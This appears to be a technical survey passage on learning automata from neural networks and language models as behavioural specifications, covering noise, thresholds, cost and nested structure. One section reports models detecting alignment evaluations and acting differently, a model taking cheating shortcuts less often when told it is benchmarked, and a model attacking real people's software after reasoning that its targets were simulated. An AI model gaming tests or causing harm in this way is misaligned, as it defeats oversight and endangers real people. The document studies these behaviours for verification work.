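The approval agent rejects every log that contains an unapproved payment. In the finished observation table, the cell in row $pa$ and column $p$ holds the answer for $pap$, which should be no. Suppose the agent happens to answer yes.

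| Row | $\varepsilon$ | $p$ | Same row as |
|---|---|---|---|
| $pa$, correct answer | no | no | $p$ |
| $pa$, wrong answer | no | yes | none |

No access word has the row "no, yes", so the learner makes $pa$ a fourth state. It asks three more queries ($paa$, $paap$ and $papp$), gets correct answers, and the table is closed again. In the new automaton, a payment leads from the false state back to No approval. The automaton therefore accepts $pap$ followed by any acceptable log, such as $papap$, but the agent rejects all of these logs.

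Without noise, an extracted automaton can have too few states but never too many. A single wrong answer breaks this guarantee. If the learner has stored a wrong answer for $pap$, a perfect teacher could return $pap$ as a counterexample, but L* has no rule for resolving the contradiction. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024), in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, conclude that a learner with any wrong membership answer cannot build a correct automaton unless it can repair such answers.

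If 1% of answers are wrong, there is a 10% chance of at least one error in 11 queries. Learning a 22-state automaton may take 1,657 queries, so an error is almost certain. A 95% chance of getting all 1,657 answers right would require an error rate of about 1 in 32,000.

### Mistake or loophole?

Whether "yes" for $pap$ is a mistake depends on what the automaton should describe. Some researchers consult a language model about a rule that exists outside it. In _L*LM_ (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi et al., 2024), the model reads a description of a robot's task and judges whether the robot may visit colored tiles in a given order. One of the rules is that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. If the model gets this wrong, the learner should correct the error. _L*LM_ also lets the model answer "unsure", and the learner then queries another word. This option greatly improved the results,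 because the model's reasoning had often expressed uncertainty before the model made up an answer.

When the goal is to describe the network itself, its answers define the target. If it reliably accepts $pap$, it has a loophole, and an automaton without that loophole is wrong. A method that "corrects" the answer would remove behavior that the extraction should reveal. The only noise is then the random variation between repeated runs on the same input.

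### Setting a threshold

If a network accepts a word on some runs and rejects it on others, the word has an acceptance probability instead of a verdict. One way to get a fixed language is to choose a threshold $\theta$ and define

$$L_\theta = \{w : \Pr[\text{the network accepts } w] \geq \theta\}.$$

The teacher runs the network $m$ times on each word and compares the share of acceptances with $\theta$. By Hoeffding's bound, this share is within $\alpha$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\gamma$ if

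$$m \geq \frac{1}{2\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, this gives 265 runs, which is enough to classify a word with an acceptance probability of 0.6 against a threshold of 0.5. A word with a probability of exactly 0.5 could still be classified either way. To tell these two words apart reliably, the teacher needs a cutoff of 0.55 and about 1,060 runs for each.

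The 99% confidence applies to one query. To be 99% confident about all 1,657 queries together, the teacher needs 636 runs for each, or about 1.05 million runs. This assumes that every word's probability is at least 0.1 away from the threshold. At a distance of 0.01, 99% confidence about a single query takes about 26,500 runs. The teacher doesn't need to repeat a query if the answer is a single token whose probability it can read directly. But if the model reasons before it answers, the probability depends on all the reasoning it might write, so the teacher usually has to sample.

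There may also be no DFA that recognizes the language $L_\theta$. Michael Rabin showed in 1963 that this can happen even for a machine with finitely many states and random transitions. He also proved that a DFA does recognize such a machine's language if every word's acceptance probability differs from the threshold by at least some fixed positive amount.

The threshold determines which violations the automaton can show. If an agent makes an unapproved payment on 40% of runs, a threshold of 0.5 records this as a refusal. For a safety requirement, the threshold should be no higher than the largest tolerable violation rate. A PDFA would keep the probabilities instead of applying a threshold.

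### Errors that repetition cannot fix

Repeating a question reveals the answer the model gives most often, which may not be the correct one. If a model answers a question about an outside rule correctly on 40% of runs, a majority vote over 101 answers is right only about 2% of the time. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez call this a persistent error in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (2026). They found several when they asked GPT-4o-mini whether binary numbers were divisible by 3.

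Their algorithm, CAPAL, does not trust individual cells. To decide whether two histories lead to the same state, it compares their answers over many suffixes. If each answer is wrong with probability $\eta$, two histories in the same state still disagree whenever exactly one of the two answers is wrong. This happens on a fraction

$$p_0 = 2\eta(1-\eta)$$

of suffixes, or 18% for $\eta = 0.1$. CAPAL treats the histories as different only if they disagree on more than $p_0$ plus a margin for sampling error. If $pap$ is the only wrong answer among 20 suffixes, $p$ and $pa$ disagree on 5% of them, so CAPAL keeps them in one state.

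CAPAL also assumes an exact equivalence oracle, which always finds a counterexample if there is one and labels it correctly. In one example, the target accepts words with an even number of $a$'s, but the model wrongly accepts the word $a$. CAPAL still separates $\varepsilon$ from $a$, because they disagree on 37.5% of suffixes, more than the 30% limit, but it marks both states as accepting. The oracle then returns $a$ as a counterexample, and its label overrides the model's answer. Chen and colleagues prove that CAPAL finds the exact automaton with high probability under these assumptions.

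They tested it with GPT-4o answering membership queries about languages described in English. LearnAnyway, an older algorithm, replaces wrong answers with the labels of counterexamples. The last three columns show the share of languages each algorithm learned exactly.

| How the model answered | Wrong answers | L* | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| directly | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
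| after reasoning | 6.8% | 39% | 50% | 57% |
| after reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 71% | 68% |
| after reasoning, with similar examples | 4.7% | 54% | 71% | 82% |
| by writing a program that answers | 1.3% | 68% | 79% | 93% |

The paper describes a collection of 200 languages, but every share in the table is a multiple of 1/28, so the table probably covers only 28. LearnAnyway's one win would then be by a single language. CAPAL's failures suggest either that a real model's errors do not fit the theorem's assumptions or that some runs reached a limit.

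### CAPAL when the network is the subject

CAPAL's central assumption is that the correct answers differ from the model's. When the goal is to describe the network, however, the model's usual answer is correct by definition. If the network really accepts $pap$, CAPAL's comparison still treats this as noise, and only a counterexample could restore the loophole. Having the model write a program gives the fewest errors in the table, but the automaton then describes the program instead of the model's own answers.

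There is also no exact equivalence oracle for networks in general. Chen and colleagues tested oracles that miss an existing counterexample up to 10% of the time. CAPAL was usually right in 80% to 95% of runs, and asking the oracle up to four times brought this close to 100%. But random tests miss rare behavior, such as the hidden rule about logs that begin with 20 approvals, far more than 10% of the time.

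CAPAL can be useful for building a controller even without an exact oracle. In *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026), a language model answers queries about an instruction for a Minecraft player, and the system tests each automaton by running it in the game. For the instruction to collect diamonds but sleep at night, the controller succeeded in all five trials. The controller is guaranteed to obey the learned automata, but these may not capture the whole instruction.

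### Random and structured deviations

The effect of wrong answers also depends on whether they follow a pattern. In _Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise_, Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022) took random DFAs with up to about 50 states and flipped a small share of their answers at random. Each answer stayed fixed once the learner asked for it. They ran a version of L* with random tests and at most 250 rounds, and compared the learned DFA with the original.

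| Answers flipped | Words on which the learned and original DFAs disagree |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

Learning removed most of the noise when at most 0.15% of answers were wrong, but increased it at 0.25% and above. In a longer version of the study, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) report that the learned automata averaged 183 states with 1% noise and 67 with 0.1%, compared with about 20 to 60 in the originals.

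The researchers also tried a structured deviation. They gave each letter a number and made the device accept every word in the original language plus every word whose numbers add up to zero or less. Learning never removed this deviation, even when it affected only 0.025% of words. On average, the learned automaton was closer to the altered device than to the original DFA.

That is a failure if the goal is to recover the original rule, and at most a small success if the goal is to describe the device. The learned automaton described the device slightly better than the original DFA did when the deviation affected about 0.14% of words or fewer, and worse when the deviation was larger.

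Purely random flips have no short description. Khmelnitsky and colleagues proved that the resulting language is almost surely too irregular for any program to list its words, so the best available specification is a rule with an error rate. In Ye and colleagues' version, some devices accepted a random half of all words that began with a forbidden sequence. The learned automata were somewhat closer to rejecting all of these words than to accepting them all. This gives a cleaner description of a protocol, but it could hide that a network sometimes accepts such words.

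### The prompt is part of the input

A language model's answer depends on the whole prompt, including instructions, examples and sometimes earlier answers. In the CAPAL experiments, asking the model to reason first cut the error rate from 15.6% to 6.8%, so the two prompts must often have produced different answers. In the robot experiments, each prompt included the responses to previous queries. The answer to the fiftieth query could therefore depend on the first 49, and asking the same questions in a different order might have produced a different automaton.

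The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for every query and keep the surrounding text fixed. If $c$ is that text, the learner then has a well-defined target,

$$L_c = \{w : \Pr[\text{the network accepts } w \text{ in context } c] \geq \theta\}.$$

The resulting automaton describes the network only in context $c$. An investigator can repeat the extraction in another context, compare the two automata, and run the network in both contexts on any word on which the automata differ.

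### Queries that look like tests

L* queries the model on many strange inputs, such as logs with payments in odd places. A capable model may recognize these as tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

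If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, the learned automaton describes only the model's behavior under testing. More queries of the same kind do not help, because they only make the description of $L_c$ more accurate. The automaton could satisfy a requirement that the model violates in ordinary use. A PAC guarantee would not rule this out, because its test words are presented in the same artificial context.

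The 96% figure does not show that this happens. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test and acting differently because of it, and argues that Anthropic has published little about the size or direction of the effect for Mythos 5.2. Also, AISI's figure comes from alignment evaluations, so the rate for short queries about brackets or payments could be quite different.

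*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the statement was correct. A specification learned from artificial queries could therefore make a model look worse than it is in use, as well as better.

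A small experiment did find a strong effect from announcing a test, but only for one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task in which models could cheat by taking a shortcut, and added one line to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The added line cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

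A forbidden word that the network accepts during extraction is a real violation in that context, even if the network believed it was being tested. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of AISI's security evaluations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and that it frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

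An investigator can test for a particular cue by adding it to the alphabet. Let $t$ stand for the line about the benchmark. The line has an effect if some continuation separates the histories $\varepsilon$ and $t$. With a threshold of 0.5, the automaton would miss the drop from 34% to 7% in how often Fable 5.2 takes the shortcut, because both rates are below the threshold. With a threshold halfway between these rates, 146 runs per context are enough to tell them apart with 99% confidence, while telling 57% from 53% in the same way would take about 6,600. This method tests only the cues that the investigator thinks to include, and a model may recognize a test from other cues.

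## What fails as models and tasks grow

The query bound depends only on the automaton and the length of the counterexamples, so adding weights to a network does not by itself increase the number of queries, though each query takes more computation. The bigger problem is that larger networks read tens of thousands of different tokens and handle nested text. An automaton that describes this behavior may need thousands of states, or no finite automaton may be enough.

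### The price of a vocabulary

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an automaton of 100 states, the $kn^2$ term in the bound for L* comes to 500 million membership queries. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) reports single runs that used up to about 30 million tokens and cost up to about $50, which suggests a price of very roughly $1.70 per million tokens. The table shows what queries of 100 tokens each would cost at that price.

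| States | Membership queries | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 million | 500 million | $830 |
| 100 | 500 million | 50 billion | $83,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | $8.3 million |

If an agent's prompt is 10,000 tokens long, these figures rise by a factor of 100, though discounts for repeated text would offset part of the increase. The estimates also leave out the search for counterexamples.

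A better learner needs far fewer queries. An automaton with 100 states and 50,000 tokens has 5 million transitions, and a well-balanced discrimination tree with 100 leaves is about seven levels deep. The learner can find where every transition leads with about 35 million queries, for less than $6,000, so cost alone does not rule out an automaton of this size. But a learner that treats every token separately still has to test every transition, and many of these tests would only show that another ordinary word does not change the state.

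The usual remedy is to group tokens or whole messages into a few symbols, as in the agent models, but this hides differences within each group. The learner then needs concrete text for each symbol to ask queries. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues store the most frequent commands in each of their categories. Those commands could supply the text, but the queries would then test only typical members of each category.

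### Conditions instead of symbols

A symbolic automaton labels its transitions with conditions, such as "any payment below $1,000", so one transition can cover infinitely many symbols. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2021) uses a definition in which a program must be able to combine conditions with AND, OR and NOT and decide whether any symbol satisfies the result. A computer can then still compare two automata by running them side by side.

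The purchasing agent pays invoices below $1,000 immediately and larger ones only after an approval. If amounts are whole dollars up to a million, an ordinary DFA needs a million arrows for payments out of every state. In the state without an approval, a symbolic automaton needs only two. The arrow for payments below $1,000 stays in that state, and the arrow for larger payments leads to Breach. If the learner is given that there is a single boundary, it can find that boundary by halving the range about 20 times.

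*Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) describes learners that combine L* or TTT with a method for learning the conditions on transitions. In *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata Over Rational Numbers*, Hagedorn, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) extended L* to conditions on rational numbers, where repeated halving may never reach a boundary such as 1/3 exactly.

Conditions are easier to learn when they are numerical ranges. If each symbol is instead a combination of yes-or-no properties, a condition can be any Boolean formula over those properties. An automaton that reads one symbol and accepts it if the formula is true is then as hard to learn as the formula. For conditions of this type, Fisman and colleagues proved the first negative result about learning symbolic automata with membership and equivalence queries.

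Huang and Peleska (2026) show in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* how an ordinary learner for finite alphabets can handle an infinite one. They choose a few concrete inputs to represent all the others. For every two conditions that can hold together, the chosen inputs must include one that satisfies both. If two output formulas differ anywhere in that overlap, the chosen inputs must also include one from the overlap on which they differ.

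In their example, the inputs are integers. The machine's conditions are $x \leq 0$, $x > 0$, even, odd, between −10 and 10, and outside that range. Its possible outputs are $0$, $x$, $x^2$, $2x$ and $x+1$. The general bound for six conditions and five formulas is 210 inputs, but here −11, −2, 7 and 14 are enough. If two machines built from these conditions and formulas agree on every sequence of these four inputs, they agree on every sequence of integers. The input 1 would be a poor choice because $x$ and $x^2$ are equal there.

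The learner must be given every possible condition and output formula in advance, and a limit on the number of states. For conventional software, source code analysis can supply these. A language model has no source code that lists its conditions, so an investigator would have to guess, for example, that 5,000 names are interchangeable. If 299 randomly chosen names prove interchangeable in tests, the investigator can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the 5,000 are exceptions, which could still be 50 names.

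Some methods avoid this requirement by learning from examples without queries. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* presents an algorithm that starts with broad numerical ranges and splits them where the examples require it. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle apply passive learning to networks with very large or infinite alphabets. Like other passive methods, these can get a boundary wrong if no example lies near it.

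### Nested structure

A DFA can track nested brackets only to a fixed depth, and in the experiments with balanced parentheses, almost every counterexample added just one level. With several kinds of brackets, each new level also needs more states than the last, because the DFA's states must record which brackets are open and in what order. With four kinds, nesting up to three levels deep takes 86 states, and nesting up to ten takes about 1.4 million.

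A context-free grammar describes nesting of any depth with a few rules. Each rule replaces a symbol with a string, which may contain the same symbol. Five rules are enough for the four kinds of brackets: $S$ can become the empty string, $(S)S$, or the same pattern with one of the other three kinds.

*Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) derives a grammar from the series of automata that L* proposes. Suppose the language is some number of $a$'s followed by equally many $b$'s. The first automaton might accept only $ab$, the next also $aabb$, and the next also $aaabbb$. Each automaton is the previous one with another copy of the same piece inserted in the middle. The algorithm looks for these repeated insertions, ignores pieces that appear only once, and turns the rest into grammar rules.

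Yellin and Weiss tested this on 15 languages, training a very small recurrent network on 10,000 strings from each. L* produced between 6 and 30 automata per network. The final grammar was correct for ten languages, nearly correct for one and wrong for four. Three of the four failures involved languages that allow alternatives in the same place, such as $ab$ or $cd$. L* found the alternatives in different rounds, and the algorithm could not combine them into one rule.

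A grammar is "correct" here if it matches the language the researchers chose, which may differ from the one the network accepts. A network with limited precision can track nesting only to a limited depth. Yellin and Weiss deliberately look for a grammar that continues the pattern beyond that depth, and they suggest using it to improve on the network's own classifications. But such a grammar is a poor descriptive specification, because it omits the depth at which the network starts to fail.

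Benoît Barbot and colleagues learn grammars more directly in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021). The user specifies which symbols open and close a level of nesting. Each correctly nested string then corresponds to one tree, so a version of L* for trees can learn the rules. The teacher looks for counterexamples by random sampling and by searching the network's hidden states. The researchers report good preliminary results on recurrent networks.

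*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* uses random trees instead of hidden states. On the 15 test languages from Barbot and colleagues' work, the learner needed between 1,062 and 4,873 membership queries per language. The target in each case was the language itself, not a neural network, so the experiment does not show how a network's mistakes would affect the method.

Barbot and colleagues' method never queries the network on badly nested strings, because it assumes that the network rejects them. For a transformer trained on one kind of bracket, the learner returned the correct two-rule grammar after 136 queries. But when the researchers ran the transformer on the badly nested strings that came up during learning, it accepted them in 33 of 78 tests. They then changed the learner to use these answers, and the transformer accepted badly nested strings in 9,535 of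 12,001 tests. The two-rule grammar was therefore a false description of this network, although the figures don't give an error rate for typical strings, because the learner chose the tests.

The new learner's tree automaton had 53 states instead of 2, so accuracy on bad strings required a much longer description. The learner also still has to be told which symbols are brackets. *V-Star* (Jia and Tan, 2024) infers this from sample inputs to computer programs, such as XML documents, but its grammars again cover only correctly nested inputs.

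Grammars are also harder to compare than DFAs. No algorithm can decide for every pair of context-free grammars whether they generate the same strings. Equivalence is decidable for the grammars that Barbot and colleagues learn, because the symbols determine the nesting. But the languages they generate generally have no unique smallest automaton, so two correct learners can return different descriptions of the same network.

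### Too large to review

An automaton with 5,000 states and 50 symbols has 250,000 transitions, which would take a person about 17 working weeks to check at ten seconds each. A reviewer can instead write requirements and look only at the violations a computer finds. But this method finds only the kinds of fault someone thought to describe, and people read specifications partly to notice faults nobody anticipated.

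Smaller automata are easier to review but usually less faithful. A standard state-merging algorithm built an automaton with 59,510 states from recorded runs of SWE-agent before reaching its two-minute time limit. Cho and colleagues built an automaton with only 25 states for the same agent, but it records only the last action.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) measures this loss for a recurrent network that warns when an agent's run is about to fail. It pairs the network with small DFAs, which averaged between 5 and 32 states depending on the benchmark and how far ahead they had to warn. On average, the DFAs kept 91% of the network's score for ranking risky situations. They agreed less well on individual alarms, reproducing 71% to 98% of the network's. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, only 37% to 76% of the DFAs' alarms matched one from the network.

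The number of states is also an imperfect measure of readability. A symbolic automaton can have few states and transitions because its conditions are complicated. Fisman and colleagues therefore measure size by the number of states, the largest number of transitions out of a state, and the size of the largest condition. Splitting a condition of size $l$ into simple ones can produce up to $2^l$ transitions, so one transition with a condition of size 10 may replace as many as 1,024 simple ones. Only experiments with reviewers could show whether people understand one complicated condition better than many simple ones.

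### Language models as learners

Language models might learn more efficiently than L* if they could guess a rule from a few answers. Menaged and colleagues tested this on 80 random automata with two symbols and 2 to 9 states. A program answered the models' membership and equivalence queries exactly. Each model could ask up to twice as many queries as the better of L* and TTT needed for the same automaton.

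The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 85% of the automata with 4 or 5 states. No model identified more than 25% of those with 8 or 9 states, while L* and TTT identified every automaton. When Gemini succeeded on automata with 8 or 9 states, it used about 46% more queries than TTT. Models that did not reason before answering never identified an automaton with 4 or more states.

Some failures came from poor choices of queries. In others, the model had collected enough answers for an ordinary passive algorithm to work out the automaton, but did not work it out itself. The models also repeated queries and proposed automata that earlier answers had ruled out. After about 60 queries, even the most consistent model wasted about 20% of its queries in these two ways.

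Gemini sometimes needed fewer queries than the classical algorithms. For the language of words that contain at least one $b$, it made three equivalence queries, proposing the automaton that rejects everything, then the one that accepts everything, and then the correct one. TTT needed nine queries, but only two were equivalence queries. When the system being learned is a neural network, an equivalence query can take thousands of tests, so Gemini's approach would usually require more tests. In 92.5% of tasks, it made more equivalence queries than the automaton had states, which the classical algorithms never do.

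In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked models to find regular expressions, a compact notation for regular languages, without membership queries. The smallest DFAs for these expressions had 3 to 9 states. After each wrong proposal, a program returned counterexamples, and the model explained its mistake and tried again. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, found the correct expression. Depth is the number of repetition operators nested inside one another.

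| Depth | Random examples only | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |

With the full method, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 85.7% at depth 4. Liu and colleagues combined similar counterexamples into patterns, such as "S, any digit, #run", which stands for ten strings. At depth 2, this raised gpt-oss-120B's success rate from 47.6% to 85.7%. L* could not run under these conditions because it needs membership queries, so the results do not show whether the models learn better than classical algorithms.

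Stronger models have appeared since both studies, so the success rates probably understate what agents can do now. But L* and TTT already solve all of Menaged and colleagues' tasks, and an agent that can run code could use them. A language model may be more useful for suggesting unusual test words to the teacher. A bad suggestion would waste a query but could not introduce an error, because the answer would still come from the network.

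### The largest faithful extractions

The largest network from which query learning has produced a faithful extraction appears to be the 7-billion-parameter model that Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade studied. Menaged and colleagues' experiments included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many.

The model in that extraction could write only two symbols and a line break, so its behavior was much simpler than ordinary text. The GPT-2 experiments in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) used an ordinary token vocabulary, but the model dates from 2019 and its output was restricted.

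Which extracted automaton captures the richest behavior depends on the measure. The automaton that Muškardin's team extracted in the TAYSIR competition stands out for its size, with 7,708 states. Mayr and colleagues extracted a 660-state automaton for file system logs that records probabilities only coarsely but describes a more realistic task.

Cho et al. and Lopez-Miguel et al. model complete agents, and their models cover much more varied behavior. But they built these models from recorded runs instead of queries, and it is uncertain how faithfully the models describe the agents.
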